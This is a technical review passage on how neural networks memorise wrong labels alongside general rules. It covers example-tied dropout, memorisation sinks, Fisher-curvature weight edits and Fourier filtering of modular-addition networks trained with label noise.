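*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) constructs a network in which some neurons store the flipped labels and others compute the general rule, a separation also found in Madhow and Wang's bumps. Maini and colleagues' training method, example-tied dropout, produces a similar division.

The method divides the neurons or channels in each layer into two groups. The generalisation neurons are active for every sample. Each training sample gets a fixed, randomly chosen subset of the memorisation neurons, which are active only when the network trains on a sample assigned to them. These subsets can overlap. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorisation neurons.

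Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 in this way with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the memorisation neurons. The last column shows how many wrong labels the network would then match by chance if it made errors as often on these pictures as on new ones and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes.

| Dataset | Clean training samples | Wrong labels reproduced | Test accuracy | Wrong labels matched by chance |
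|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% | 1.2% |

The network now gave the wrong labels barely more often than chance. Most of the clean training pictures it no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so the memorisation neurons had also been storing naturally occurring exceptions.

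A lack of capacity alone does not explain the result. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues compared example-tied dropout with ordinary dropout and with a network that had only 40% of its connections. Both alternatives still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong labels. In the version of example-tied dropout where each sample used more memorisation neurons, enlarging the generalisation group from 10% to 60% of the neurons raised the share of wrong labels that survived from 2.8% to 6.9%, and raised accuracy on clean training samples from 86.9% to 95.0%.

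Example-tied dropout shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so. In this method, the active subset of memorisation neurons identifies the sample, so these neurons can learn to push a particular cat towards "dog" without first recognising the cat from its pixels. An ordinary network has to find the distinguishing features in the picture itself, using neurons that other pictures also activate. Liu and Lu examine the separate question of whether small networks for modular addition can be split after ordinary training.

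### Which corruptions can be confined

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested example-tied dropout on 1,000 corrupted training samples of different kinds. It worked well when the wrong labels were random, but failed when the corrupted pictures all shared a small pattern and a wrong label, because the generalisation neurons learned the pattern as they would any other shared feature.

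A method called Potion had the opposite strengths. It modifies the weights that matter most for known corrupted samples, changing more weights until the network stops reproducing those samples' labels. This worked for the shared pattern, but with random wrong labels it ruined the network's accuracy on normal pictures. Schoepf and colleagues infer that an ordinary network does not store unrelated wrong labels in one small set of weights. Each label could still depend on its own small set, but removing a thousand such sets might damage most of the network.

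Their own method, REM, adds new neurons after ordinary training. It first trains the original neurons to stop reproducing the known wrong labels, then repairs the resulting damage by training on the full dataset with the new neurons attached. All known corrupted samples share the same subset of new neurons, which makes it easier for this subset to store the wrong labels in place of the original neurons. Finally, the researchers discard the new neurons. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 over three kinds of corruption and over different shares of corrupted samples known in advance.

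| Method | Corrupted samples classified as their true label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Example-tied dropout | 57.0% | 88.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Nanfack and Belilovsky applied example-tied dropout to the photographs of celebrities. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of new photographs was about 45% with the memorisation neurons active and about 80% without them. Blond men were rare but numerous enough to share learnable features, so the network did not need to memorise each one.

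### Memorisation sinks in language models

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to language models that memorise repeated text. They first tried to remove memorised text from ordinarily trained models by switching off the most important neurons. They had trained one model with 100 short stories repeated 128 times, and another with random sequences of words or word fragments attached to the stories. One of their two methods for finding the neurons removed the random sequences very effectively, but was less effective on the natural stories, where it also did more damage to the model's general ability.

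The random sequences are closer to mislabelled samples, since nothing in the rest of the data predicts them. The result suggests that ordinary training can leave such exceptions partly separable from general language ability, while text that resembles the rest of the data depends on the same neurons as that ability.

Ghosal and colleagues next tried to force a separation by letting repeated stories change only the memorisation neurons and all other text change only the rest. The model learned general language less well, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons also did more damage the longer the model had trained, because these neurons had contributed to the output throughout training and the others had adapted to their presence.

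Memorisation sinks avoid both problems by letting every text train the shared neurons. In the small models, 70% of the neurons in certain layers were shared, and an identifier for each text determined which of the others, the sink neurons, were active. When the model trains on one story, the shared neurons learn some of its exact wording, but training on other texts partly erases it. The sink neurons for that story are active less often, so they keep more of what they learn. A similar process may explain how example-tied dropout works, since training on correctly labelled images of cats repeatedly pushes the shared neurons back towards "cat".

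The separation depends on consistent identifiers. It held when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier but became much weaker at 50%. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sink neurons closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and unseen ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models.

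## Which weight directions carry the wrong labels

A network can fit a wrong label by changing many weights slightly, even if no single neuron matters much. Such a combined change is a direction in weight space. In a network with three weights, the direction (1, −2, 0) means raising the first weight, lowering the second by twice as much and leaving the third unchanged. Ablating neurons one at a time can miss a direction that involves hundreds of them, so some researchers look for directions that affect mislabelled samples but barely affect normal ones.

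### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a network's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. For one sample x, it is the matrix

F_x = Σ_c p(c | x) s_c s_cᵀ, with s_c = ∇ log p(c | x).

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and s_c lists how the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. The Fisher information of a dataset is the average over its N samples:

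F = (1/N) Σ_x F_x.

If the weights change by a small vector δ, the output probabilities change by about ½ δᵀFδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each measures the network's sensitivity to changes along it. A small step along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes the outputs more than an equal step in any other direction, while a step along one with an eigenvalue near zero changes almost nothing. Researchers call directions with large eigenvalues sharp and those with eigenvalues near zero flat, because F approximates the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

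*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) points out that F is calculated using labels drawn from the network's own predictions, not from the training set. A mislabelled picture of a cat therefore affects F only through the picture itself and the network's output for it.

### Sharp alone, flat on average

Several earlier studies measured curvature one sample at a time and found that it was high for memorised samples. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the usual intuition that if a network has memorised one exact sample, a slight change to the relevant weights is enough to spoil the prediction.

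Small margins could produce the same result. With two classes, F_x equals p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ, where m is the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of the predicted class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 when the margin is 2 and 0.00034 when it is 8. A sample with a small margin can therefore have about 300 times the curvature of a well-fitted one, even if their margins depend on the weights in the same way.

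Averaging over the whole dataset reverses the picture. Suppose that all N samples are sensitive to one direction with strength a. The average along that direction is also a. Now suppose that a second direction affects only one memorised sample, with strength b. The other samples contribute nothing, so the average is b/N. With N = 50,000 and b = 100a, that is

100a / 50,000 = 0.002a.

The memorised sample is a hundred times as sensitive as a normal one, but its direction is 500 times flatter in the average loss than the shared direction.

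Eigenvalues that are individually small can still have a large sum. If 5,000 mislabelled samples each have a direction of their own, each direction has an average curvature of 0.002a, but together they add up to 10a. This is why a penalty on total curvature can also work against memorisation. Jastrzębski and colleagues added such a penalty when training on CIFAR-100 with 25% of the labels redrawn at random. It slowed the fitting of these labels more than the fitting of correct ones, and the best test accuracy of one convolutional network rose from 41.7% to 60.2%.

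The argument fails if outliers share directions. In the example, 500 samples with strength 100a along the same direction would raise that direction's average to a, equal to the average along the direction that every sample shares. The wrong labels therefore lie in flat directions only if different mislabelled samples depend on different directions.

One reason for training to use flat directions once a network has fitted the normal samples is that changes along them raise the loss on those samples only slightly. *CurvDelta* (2026), a method for adding specific knowledge to a network or removing it, relies on the same fact. Under its approximation, if a weight change ΔW stays within directions of curvature at most κ, the loss on the data to be preserved rises by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖².

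In *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) had earlier found a similar division in the network's Jacobian, the table of how each output for each training sample changes with each weight. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on 9,999 CIFAR-10 pictures from three classes. The Jacobian had a few dozen strong directions among about 30,000. After training on correct labels, the part of the label vector that lay along the 50 strongest directions had 98.7% of the vector's full length. Label noise fell on the weak directions, along which gradient descent learns slowly. This agrees with the finding that networks usually learn wrong labels last.

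### Removing the flat directions from a vision transformer

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, based a method for editing networks on the averaging argument. They wanted to keep a layer's sharp directions and delete its flat ones, but the full Fisher matrix is too large to compute. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has more than 5 trillion entries.

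They used an approximation called K-FAC. For one sample, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product g aᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering the layer and g is the gradient at its output. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[g gᵀ] and A = E[a aᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For the layer above, G and A together have about 10 million entries. If u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, and v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, then u_i v_jᵀ is a direction in the layer's weights with approximate curvature λ_i μ_j.

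The edit rewrites the weight matrix W in terms of these directions, with coefficients C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j. It ranks the pairs by λ_i μ_j and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total curvature. If S is the set of pairs it keeps, the new weights are

W_edited = Σ_{(i,j) ∈ S} C_ij u_i v_jᵀ.

In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the eigenvalues might be λ = 4 and 1, and μ = 3 and 1. The four directions then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. For ρ = 0.75, the edit must keep at least 15 of that total, so it keeps the directions with curvatures 12 and 4 and sets the other two coefficients to zero.

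Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with random labels on 10% of the images. They edited the fully connected parts of the first and last of its 12 blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they edited the same layers using singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by how much they contribute to the weight matrix and needs no data.

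| | Random labels reproduced | Images with random labels classified as their true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The K-FAC edit removed most of the wrong labels without information about which labels were wrong. The edited network predicted the true label for about two-thirds of the mislabelled images, so the original network could evidently still compute the true label for these. The edited network still predicted the random label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with the 0.03% or so expected if its errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, so some of the wrong labels remained.

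Small margins alone cannot explain these results, since merely upsetting the most fragile predictions would not have raised accuracy on new images by 4.7 percentage points. But SVD removed as many of the random labels as K-FAC did, so much of the effect can be achieved by deleting weak parts of the weight matrix without measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues also chose which layers to edit by testing the results on samples they knew the network had memorised.

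In the last layer of the vision transformer, the sharpest 10% of input directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorised ones. The difference was typically larger when Merullo and colleagues used stronger weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step.

### What else the flat directions contain

In a language model with 7 billion weights, the same edit cut exact reproduction of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also damaged some abilities beyond recitation. Accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, and accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. Scores on logical reasoning tests stayed at 95% to 106% of their original values. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

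Accuracy barely fell on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. A flat direction is therefore one that few inputs depend on, whether the information it carries is right or wrong. A correctly labelled horse that is the only one of its kind in the training set contributes the same b/N to the average as a mislabelled cat. Merullo and colleagues add that some flat directions may hold precise and sophisticated computations that are rarely needed.

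K-FAC can also make directions that only one sample uses look flatter than they are. Suppose that only one of N samples has any activation along v or any gradient along u, with squared sizes α and γ respectively. The true average curvature along u vᵀ is αγ/N, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages α/N and γ/N to get αγ/N², which is N times too small. In this extreme case, the error would help the edit find memorised samples, but it means that the K-FAC ranking does not measure curvature accurately.

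### Exact Fisher information in a small network

Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a ResNet-20. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 noise images and another on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped, both to 100% training accuracy. They then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay along the k sharpest eigenvectors, and tested the network for different values of k.

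In the network with noise images, keeping about 45 of the first layer's directions brought accuracy on training and test photographs close to its best, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, by contrast, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as k increased, and about 5% of the directions were enough for both kinds of image. The earlier layers had apparently already given the noise images activations like those of photographs with the same label. This is consistent with the experiments in which a retrained last layer reproduced wrong labels that it had not been trained on.

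Flipped labels were harder to separate. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the first layer affected mislabelled samples more than clean ones. The network then gave many of the mislabelled samples their true labels, well above chance, but this did not remove the wrong labels completely.

In a convolutional layer, the third from the end, the result depended on which samples went into the Fisher matrix. With clean samples only, accuracy on normal pictures recovered at a lower k than accuracy on the wrong labels, and true labels partly reappeared. Including mislabelled samples shrank the difference. The contrast was stronger when Bernstein and colleagues edited all the layers together. In that case, only the clean-data matrix still separated the two kinds of sample.

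The loss of separation suggests that many mislabelled samples depend on the same weight directions as one another or as clean samples. If each of the 5,000 had its own direction, including them in the average would raise the curvature along each of those directions by only b/N, leaving them all flat. The first layer has only 432 weights, too few for 5,000 perpendicular directions, so some overlap is unavoidable there. The later layer could fit that many, since it has 36,864 weights in a standard ResNet-20.

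The clean-data Fisher also has a practical drawback, because computing it requires knowing which labels are correct. Merullo and colleagues did not need to know this for their vision transformer. Their network was much larger, and K-FAC may have exaggerated the flatness of directions that only a few samples use, but neither study tested both methods on the same network.

Bernstein and colleagues tried the same edit on a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Early in training, it could apply rules it had not been trained on, but it became worse at this as it memorised the limited set of training rules. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the fully connected part of its middle block recovered about half the lost performance on new rules. The edit did not help in any other part of the network.

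### Contributions of single samples

A sharp direction could get its curvature from thousands of samples or from a few very sensitive ones. To find out which, Bernstein and colleagues calculated how much each sample i contributes to the eigenvalue of eigenvector u_k:

c_i = u_kᵀ F_i u_k.

They summarised these contributions with the participation ratio,

Ψ_k = (Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²),

which is 1 if all n samples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer of the network with noise images, it fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharp end and noise images the flat end, as the averaging argument predicts.

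The network with flipped labels showed no such pattern. In its first layer, mislabelled and clean samples contributed in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions, so the mislabelled samples did not depend more on flat directions than the clean ones did. Yet keeping only the sharp directions in this layer still changed predictions more for mislabelled samples than for clean ones. Thinner margins for the mislabelled samples would explain both observations.

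In another experiment, the researchers computed F_x for one picture, removed the strongest eigenvectors of F_x from the network's weights and checked the prediction for that picture. With ten classes, F_x has at most nine eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, so to a first approximation, removing nine takes out every direction that affects the output for that picture. Normal pictures kept their labels more often than noise images or mislabelled pictures did. Mislabelled pictures switched to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one.

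The table shows average accuracy on other samples before and after the removal of nine directions.

| Picture that supplied the directions | Clean training pictures | New pictures | Outliers, given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, network with noise images | 100.0% → 99.8% | 84.3% → 83.1% | 100.0% → 99.9% |
| Noise image, same network | 100.0% → 100.0% | 84.3% → 83.4% | 100.0% → 75.6% |
| Correctly labelled, network with flipped labels | 100.0% → 99.9% | 73.4% → 72.3% | 100.0% → 99.8% |
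| Mislabelled, same network | 100.0% → 99.9% | 73.4% → 72.4% | 100.0% → 99.8% |

Removing the directions of one noise image caused the network to misclassify about a quarter of the noise images but barely changed how it classified photographs. Noise images evidently share directions, perhaps because the network processes them as a group that looks unlike any photograph. Mislabelled pictures do not form such a group, since removing the directions of one had the same small effect on all other samples as removing those of a correctly labelled picture.

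The experiment picks the weight directions that matter most for a particular picture, and clean pictures have such directions too. So although the network can lose one wrong label and keep the rest, this does not show that each wrong label is stored in its own small set of directions. Clean pictures could again be more resistant than mislabelled ones because they have larger margins, which Bernstein and colleagues did not match between the two groups.

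### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which they could calculate the effect of removing memorised information. Each sample has r informative features and d "barcode" features. The informative features determine the true labels, and each is a random sign multiplied by a fixed strength μ_j. The barcode features are random numbers with variance 1 that help identify a sample but carry no information about its labels. Each sample has r labels of size a_j, and the sign of each is flipped in training with probability ρ_j.

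Least squares then fits the given labels using both sets of features. In a finite training set, the barcodes happen to correlate slightly with the flips, so the model gives them non-zero weights. On new samples these weights add only random error. Setting them to zero after training lowers the expected squared error by

ΔR = [Σ_j 4a_j² ρ_j(1 − ρ_j)] × d / (n − r − d − 1),

where n is the number of training samples. With one informative feature, labels of ±1, a flip rate of 10%, 1,000 samples and 500 barcode features, this is 0.36 × 500/498 ≈ 0.36. The error on new samples falls from about 0.40 to 0.04. With only 100 barcode features, the improvement would be about 0.04.

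The formula assumes that the editor knows which features are barcodes. A Fisher edit has to infer this from the variance of the data along different directions, and the two sets of features can mix. An informative feature stands out from the barcodes only if

μ_j² > 1 + √(d / (n − r)).

In the example, the threshold is about 1.71. A feature with variance 3 gets a direction that is mostly its own, but one with variance 1.5 is mixed in with the barcodes, so deleting the flat directions deletes part of it too. Bernstein and colleagues found that at low flip rates it is best to keep every direction. At higher rates, it is best to keep only some, and to stop deleting when removing more noise would no longer make up for the useful information lost.

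The formula holds only if n − r is greater than d + 1, so the model has fewer weights per label than training samples and, unlike a large network, cannot fit all the flipped labels exactly. It therefore shows how partly fitted noise can end up in separate directions, but it does not describe benign overfitting, where the fit is perfect.

### Overlapping directions and the idea of two mechanisms

Two further studies examined the last layer, where Bernstein and colleagues found no separation for noise images. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, used each sample's gradient with its given label, rather than labels drawn from the network's predictions. They subtracted the average gradient and measured how many directions the remainders effectively filled:

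effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k),

where p_k is the share of the total variance along direction k. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it rose as the network fitted the wrong labels and fell again afterwards. Its peak was 28.9 without label noise and 97.1 with 60% of the labels wrong.

Wrong labels thus spread the gradients over more directions, but not necessarily over new ones. Bathula and Joshi measured how much of the mislabelled samples' gradient variation lay outside the directions spanned by the clean gradients when half the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the share was 0% for a small convolutional network, 8% for ResNet-18 and 14.5% for a vision transformer. It was 59% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but this figure is hard to interpret because they used only about 1,000 clean gradients, which can span at most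 that many of the last layer's roughly 51,000 dimensions.

*Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (Si, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares the last-layer weights of networks trained on clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 labels. At low corruption, the strongest directions stayed nearly the same and the noise affected the weak ones. At higher levels, the strong directions changed as well. This suggests that any separation of the noise into weak directions is lost as the number of wrong labels grows. Samples could carry several labels at once, so the corruption levels are not comparable with ordinary noise rates.

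These overlaps are evidence against a look-up that works independently of the normal computation, and so is the rise in accuracy on new images after the K-FAC edit. Deleting a look-up that responded only to its own training images would not improve accuracy on new ones. The gain suggests that fitting the wrong labels had also altered the network's answers for ordinary images, though some of the gain may come from a general benefit of simplifying the weights. Applying the same edit to a network trained on correct labels would help separate the two effects.

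Noise images come closer than mislabelled photographs to having a separate mechanism, because they share weight directions that photographs barely need. When photographs have flipped labels, the network predicts their true labels again after an edit to its weights. This is consistent with an override, or many small changes, on top of a computation that still produces the true labels.

Even a perfect separation of directions would not establish two mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can both involve every weight in a layer, so the same neurons could fit both normal and mislabelled samples. In the barcode model, as in the earlier linear model with ten wrong labels, one calculation sets all the weights.

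## Small networks that can be read weight by weight

Mathematicians can write down weights that solve modular addition exactly, so researchers can train a small network partly on wrong sums and compare its weights with that solution. In an image classifier, nobody knows in advance what the normal computation looks like in the weights, so researchers can only estimate which parts of the network belong to it.

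### A table with a rule and exceptions

In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses this small case to contrast two ways of fitting the training data: storing every training sum in a look-up table and learning the rule. The table has no answer for 2 + 4 if that sum was left out of the training set, but the rule still gives 1.

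The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size or order. Changing one number in a sum always changes the answer, so the network can't get a new sum right by copying the answer to a similar one. High accuracy on new sums therefore shows that it has learned the rule. If a training sum is given a randomly chosen wrong answer, the network can fit it only by memorising it.

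Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables like this one for addition, division and other operations. The title refers to the delayed generalization they observed. On division modulo 97, a network fitted its training set in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to answer new cases correctly.

In an appendix, the researchers added outliers by replacing the answers to k training equations with answers from other equations, for values of k up to 3,000. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, and extra outliers hardly changed how long this took. Up to about 1,000 outliers had little effect on accuracy on new equations. The tables had roughly 9,400 or 14,400 entries, so 1,000 outliers would be 14% to 21% of a training set covering half a table. With more outliers, networks needed to train on a larger share of the table to learn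 the rule.

Many networks learned the rule and also fitted the outliers. Power and colleagues had considered that the networks might instead give the correct answers for the outliers, or fit the outliers and fail to learn the rule. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show how the networks did both.

### How waves can add two numbers

Liu and Lu studied the simplest network that can do this, with one hidden layer. Neuron m has a list of weights for each possible first number, another for each second number and a third for each answer. For the sum a + b, the logit of answer c is

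Σ_m w_m[c] φ(u_m[a] + v_m[b]) + μ[c],

where φ is the non-linear rule and μ[c] is a constant. When φ squares its input, a known solution makes all three lists waves of the same frequency ω. Leaving out their size, they are

u[a] = cos(2πωa/P + α), v[b] = cos(2πωb/P + β), w[c] = cos(2πωc/P + γ), with α + β = γ.

The frequency is the number of complete waves between 0 and P, and the phases α, β and γ shift each wave sideways. Frequencies and phases can differ between neurons, but each neuron's phases must satisfy α + β = γ.

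Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, write out why this works. Call the three angles A, B and C. Squaring cos A + cos B produces a term cos(A + B), and multiplying this by cos C produces

½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πω(a + b − c)/P).

The phases cancel in this term because α + β = γ, and the term is largest, at ½, when c is the correct answer. The other terms still contain phases, which vary from neuron to neuron, so these terms largely cancel across a wide network.

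One frequency is not enough in practice. With P = 113 and ω = 1, an answer that is off by one gets 99.8% of the correct answer's score. If the network uses all 56 frequencies equally, the cosines add up to 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. The addition rule is therefore spread across many neurons, none of which can add on its own.

No exact formula is known for networks with ReLU, but training leads them to a similar solution. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that their input weights are closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. The phases still satisfy α + β = γ almost exactly in the neurons with a clear wave.

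In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why training produces waves. While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron develops almost independently of the others. A frequency's strength in one list grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of its strengths in the other two. A frequency that starts slightly ahead therefore grows at an increasing rate, and its phases align. Weight decay eliminates neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

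Their analysis also suggests why wrong labels do not prevent this. Random answers push the waves in no consistent direction, so on average a noise rate of ε only multiplies the push towards the rule by 1 − ε. Even with 80% wrong labels, about a fifth of it remains. In an experiment with 10% random labels, the push that made periodic neurons grow came almost entirely from correctly labelled sums. (The same analysis traces the early lead of wrong labels in this task to how often they match the labels of other sums that share a number.)

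### Filtering out the wrong answers

Liu and Lu trained ReLU networks of up to 4,097 neurons to compute sums modulo 113, and drew each wrong label from the 112 incorrect answers. When many of the labels were wrong, the networks fitted their training labels but did badly on new sums.

After training, Liu and Lu applied a frequency filter. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights w and kept only that frequency in all three lists. They put everything else, the residual, into a second network of the same size.

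With 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums. The residual network did poorly on them but still reproduced most of the wrong labels. The original network had evidently learned most of what it needed to add, although this was hard to tell from its own answers.

The filter relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves, so the filter, rather than the trained network, might be supplying the rule. Swaroop's experiments help to test this, using networks of 256 neurons trained on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and three phases, then built a new network from equal-sized ideal waves with those values. The table shows accuracy on sums outside the training set, averaged over 15 random starts.

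| Noise rate | Network on first fitting its training data | Rebuilt from waves at that point | Network at the end of training | Rebuilt from waves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

When Swaroop rebuilt networks from random weights in the same way, their accuracy was about 1 in 97, the rate expected from guessing. The procedure forces each neuron to have a single frequency but does not force the phases to satisfy α + β = γ, so that relation has to come from training.

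Some of the unedited networks did much worse than guessing, probably because a network without the rule tends to give answers it has learned for sums that share a number with the new one. Those answers are always wrong for the new sum if the labels are correct, but random labels are occasionally right, which would fit the slight rise from 0.00% to 0.10% in the first column of results.

Accuracy can be high after filtering even when individual neurons contain only weak waves. In a wide network, weak waves with the right phases add up, while unrelated contributions partly cancel. The filter can therefore recover a good rule from waves too faint to determine the original network's answers.

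The filter also does not divide the network exactly, because some of the network's behaviour depends on both parts together. ReLU acts on the sum of the two parts, so the outputs of the filtered and residual networks do not add up to the original output. If the wave gives a neuron an input of 1 and the residual gives it −2, the neuron outputs 0, but the two parts processed separately would output 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

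Liu and Lu also tried a change that requires no Fourier transform, replacing ReLU, max(z, 0), in a trained network with its mirror image, max(−z, 0). Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and the network reproduced fewer wrong labels. The identity max(−z, 0) = max(z, 0) − z helps to explain this. The swap subtracts Σ_m w_m[c](u_m[a] + v_m[b]) from each logit. The subtracted term is one score for a and c plus another for b and c. Such scores cannot express modular addition, because one number alone gives no information about the answer. They can still help the network fit particular wrong labels, so changing them damages memorisation more than the addition rule.

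The filter has worked in one larger type of network. Liu and Lu trained a transformer on noisy sums and kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. The share of wrong labels the transformer reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, and accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

### Splitting the neurons instead

If the rule and the wrong labels were stored in different neurons, removing one set of neurons should work as well as filtering. Doshi and colleagues had earlier reported such a division. They trained networks of 500 neurons on half of the sums modulo 97, with squaring as the activation function, and gave 35% of the training sums random labels. Without weight decay, the networks fitted nearly all the labels and were also nearly perfect on new sums.

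They ranked the neurons by how periodic their weights were, using the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

IPR = Σ_k p_k²,

where p_k is the share of a list's squared size in the k-th entry of its Fourier transform. If the 97 entries have equal shares, the IPR is 1/97, or about 0.01. A pure wave fills only two entries, which mirror each other, so its IPR is 0.5. Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPRs of a neuron's three lists.

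The neurons fell into two groups, one with high periodicity scores and one with low scores. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the least periodic, the network stopped giving the wrong labels it had memorised but stayed accurate on new sums and on training sums with correct labels. When they started with the most periodic, the network became less accurate on new sums and still gave the memorised wrong labels. They conclude that the network has "distinct and independent sub-networks" for the two tasks.

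Of the experiments here that did not use a training method designed to separate neurons, this one shows the clearest separation. Small margins cannot fully explain the result, because the network still gave the wrong labels after one kind of removal and the correct answers after the other. In image classifiers, by contrast, ablations have mostly shown only that wrong labels are easier to disturb.

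The network still applies the rule when it receives a mislabelled sum. Doshi and colleagues found two peaks in the logits for several such sums, one at the wrong label and one at the correct answer. Without weight decay, the wrong label's peak was higher. With moderate weight decay, the peaks were similar in height and the network reproduced only some of the wrong labels. Removing the periodic neurons from this second network made it reproduce more of the wrong labels, presumably because those neurons had been supporting the correct answers. The memorising neurons thus act like a look-up that runs alongside the normal computation and overrides it when the output layer adds the two together.

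Stronger weight decay left almost no memorising neurons. The networks first fitted all the labels, then stopped fitting the wrong ones, and their training accuracy fell to roughly the share of labels that were correct. Dropout also shifted neurons towards periodic weights. Batch normalisation left the non-periodic neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output.

Networks fit wrong labels and still add correctly only when the amount of weight decay is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 10% random labels, networks without weight decay fitted all the training labels but got no new sums right. With a small amount, they fitted nearly all the wrong labels and got nearly all new sums right. With five times that amount, they no longer fitted the wrong labels but still added correctly, and with ten times that amount they failed to learn.

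Liu and Lu then tested whether neurons could be separated under heavier noise. They ranked neurons by IPR and also by a score that makes no assumption about waves:

strength = max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|).

The researchers ranked the neurons by the most each could add to any logit. They added neurons one at a time from the top of the ranking and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on a set of correctly labelled sums. They also looked for the smallest set from the bottom of the ranking that still reproduced the wrong labels.

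In wide networks the two sets did not overlap, and periodic neurons also tended to be strong. Keeping only the top set improved accuracy on new sums, especially when few labels were wrong, but filtering the whole network improved it far more. Filtering the top set afterwards raised accuracy further, but it was still well below what filtering the whole network achieved. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the neurons and mixed with what the network has memorised.

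Selecting neurons can fail where the filter succeeds. Suppose that for one mislabelled sum, each of 1,000 neurons adds 1 to the correct answer's logit through its main wave and 3 to the wrong label's logit through the rest of its weights. Keeping any 500 neurons adds 500 to the correct answer's logit and 1,500 to the wrong label's, so the network still outputs the wrong label. Filtering removes everything but the main wave from each neuron, which adds 1,000 to the correct answer's logit and nothing to the wrong label's.

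Although their conclusions make them seem further apart, both studies find that periodic neurons contribute most to the rule and that the least periodic ones are enough to reproduce the wrong labels. They disagree about how much of the rule remains outside the most periodic neurons. Doshi and colleagues pruned networks that were already almost perfect on new sums, so pruning only had to preserve the rule. Liu and Lu often started with networks that got most new sums wrong, so pruning had to restore it.

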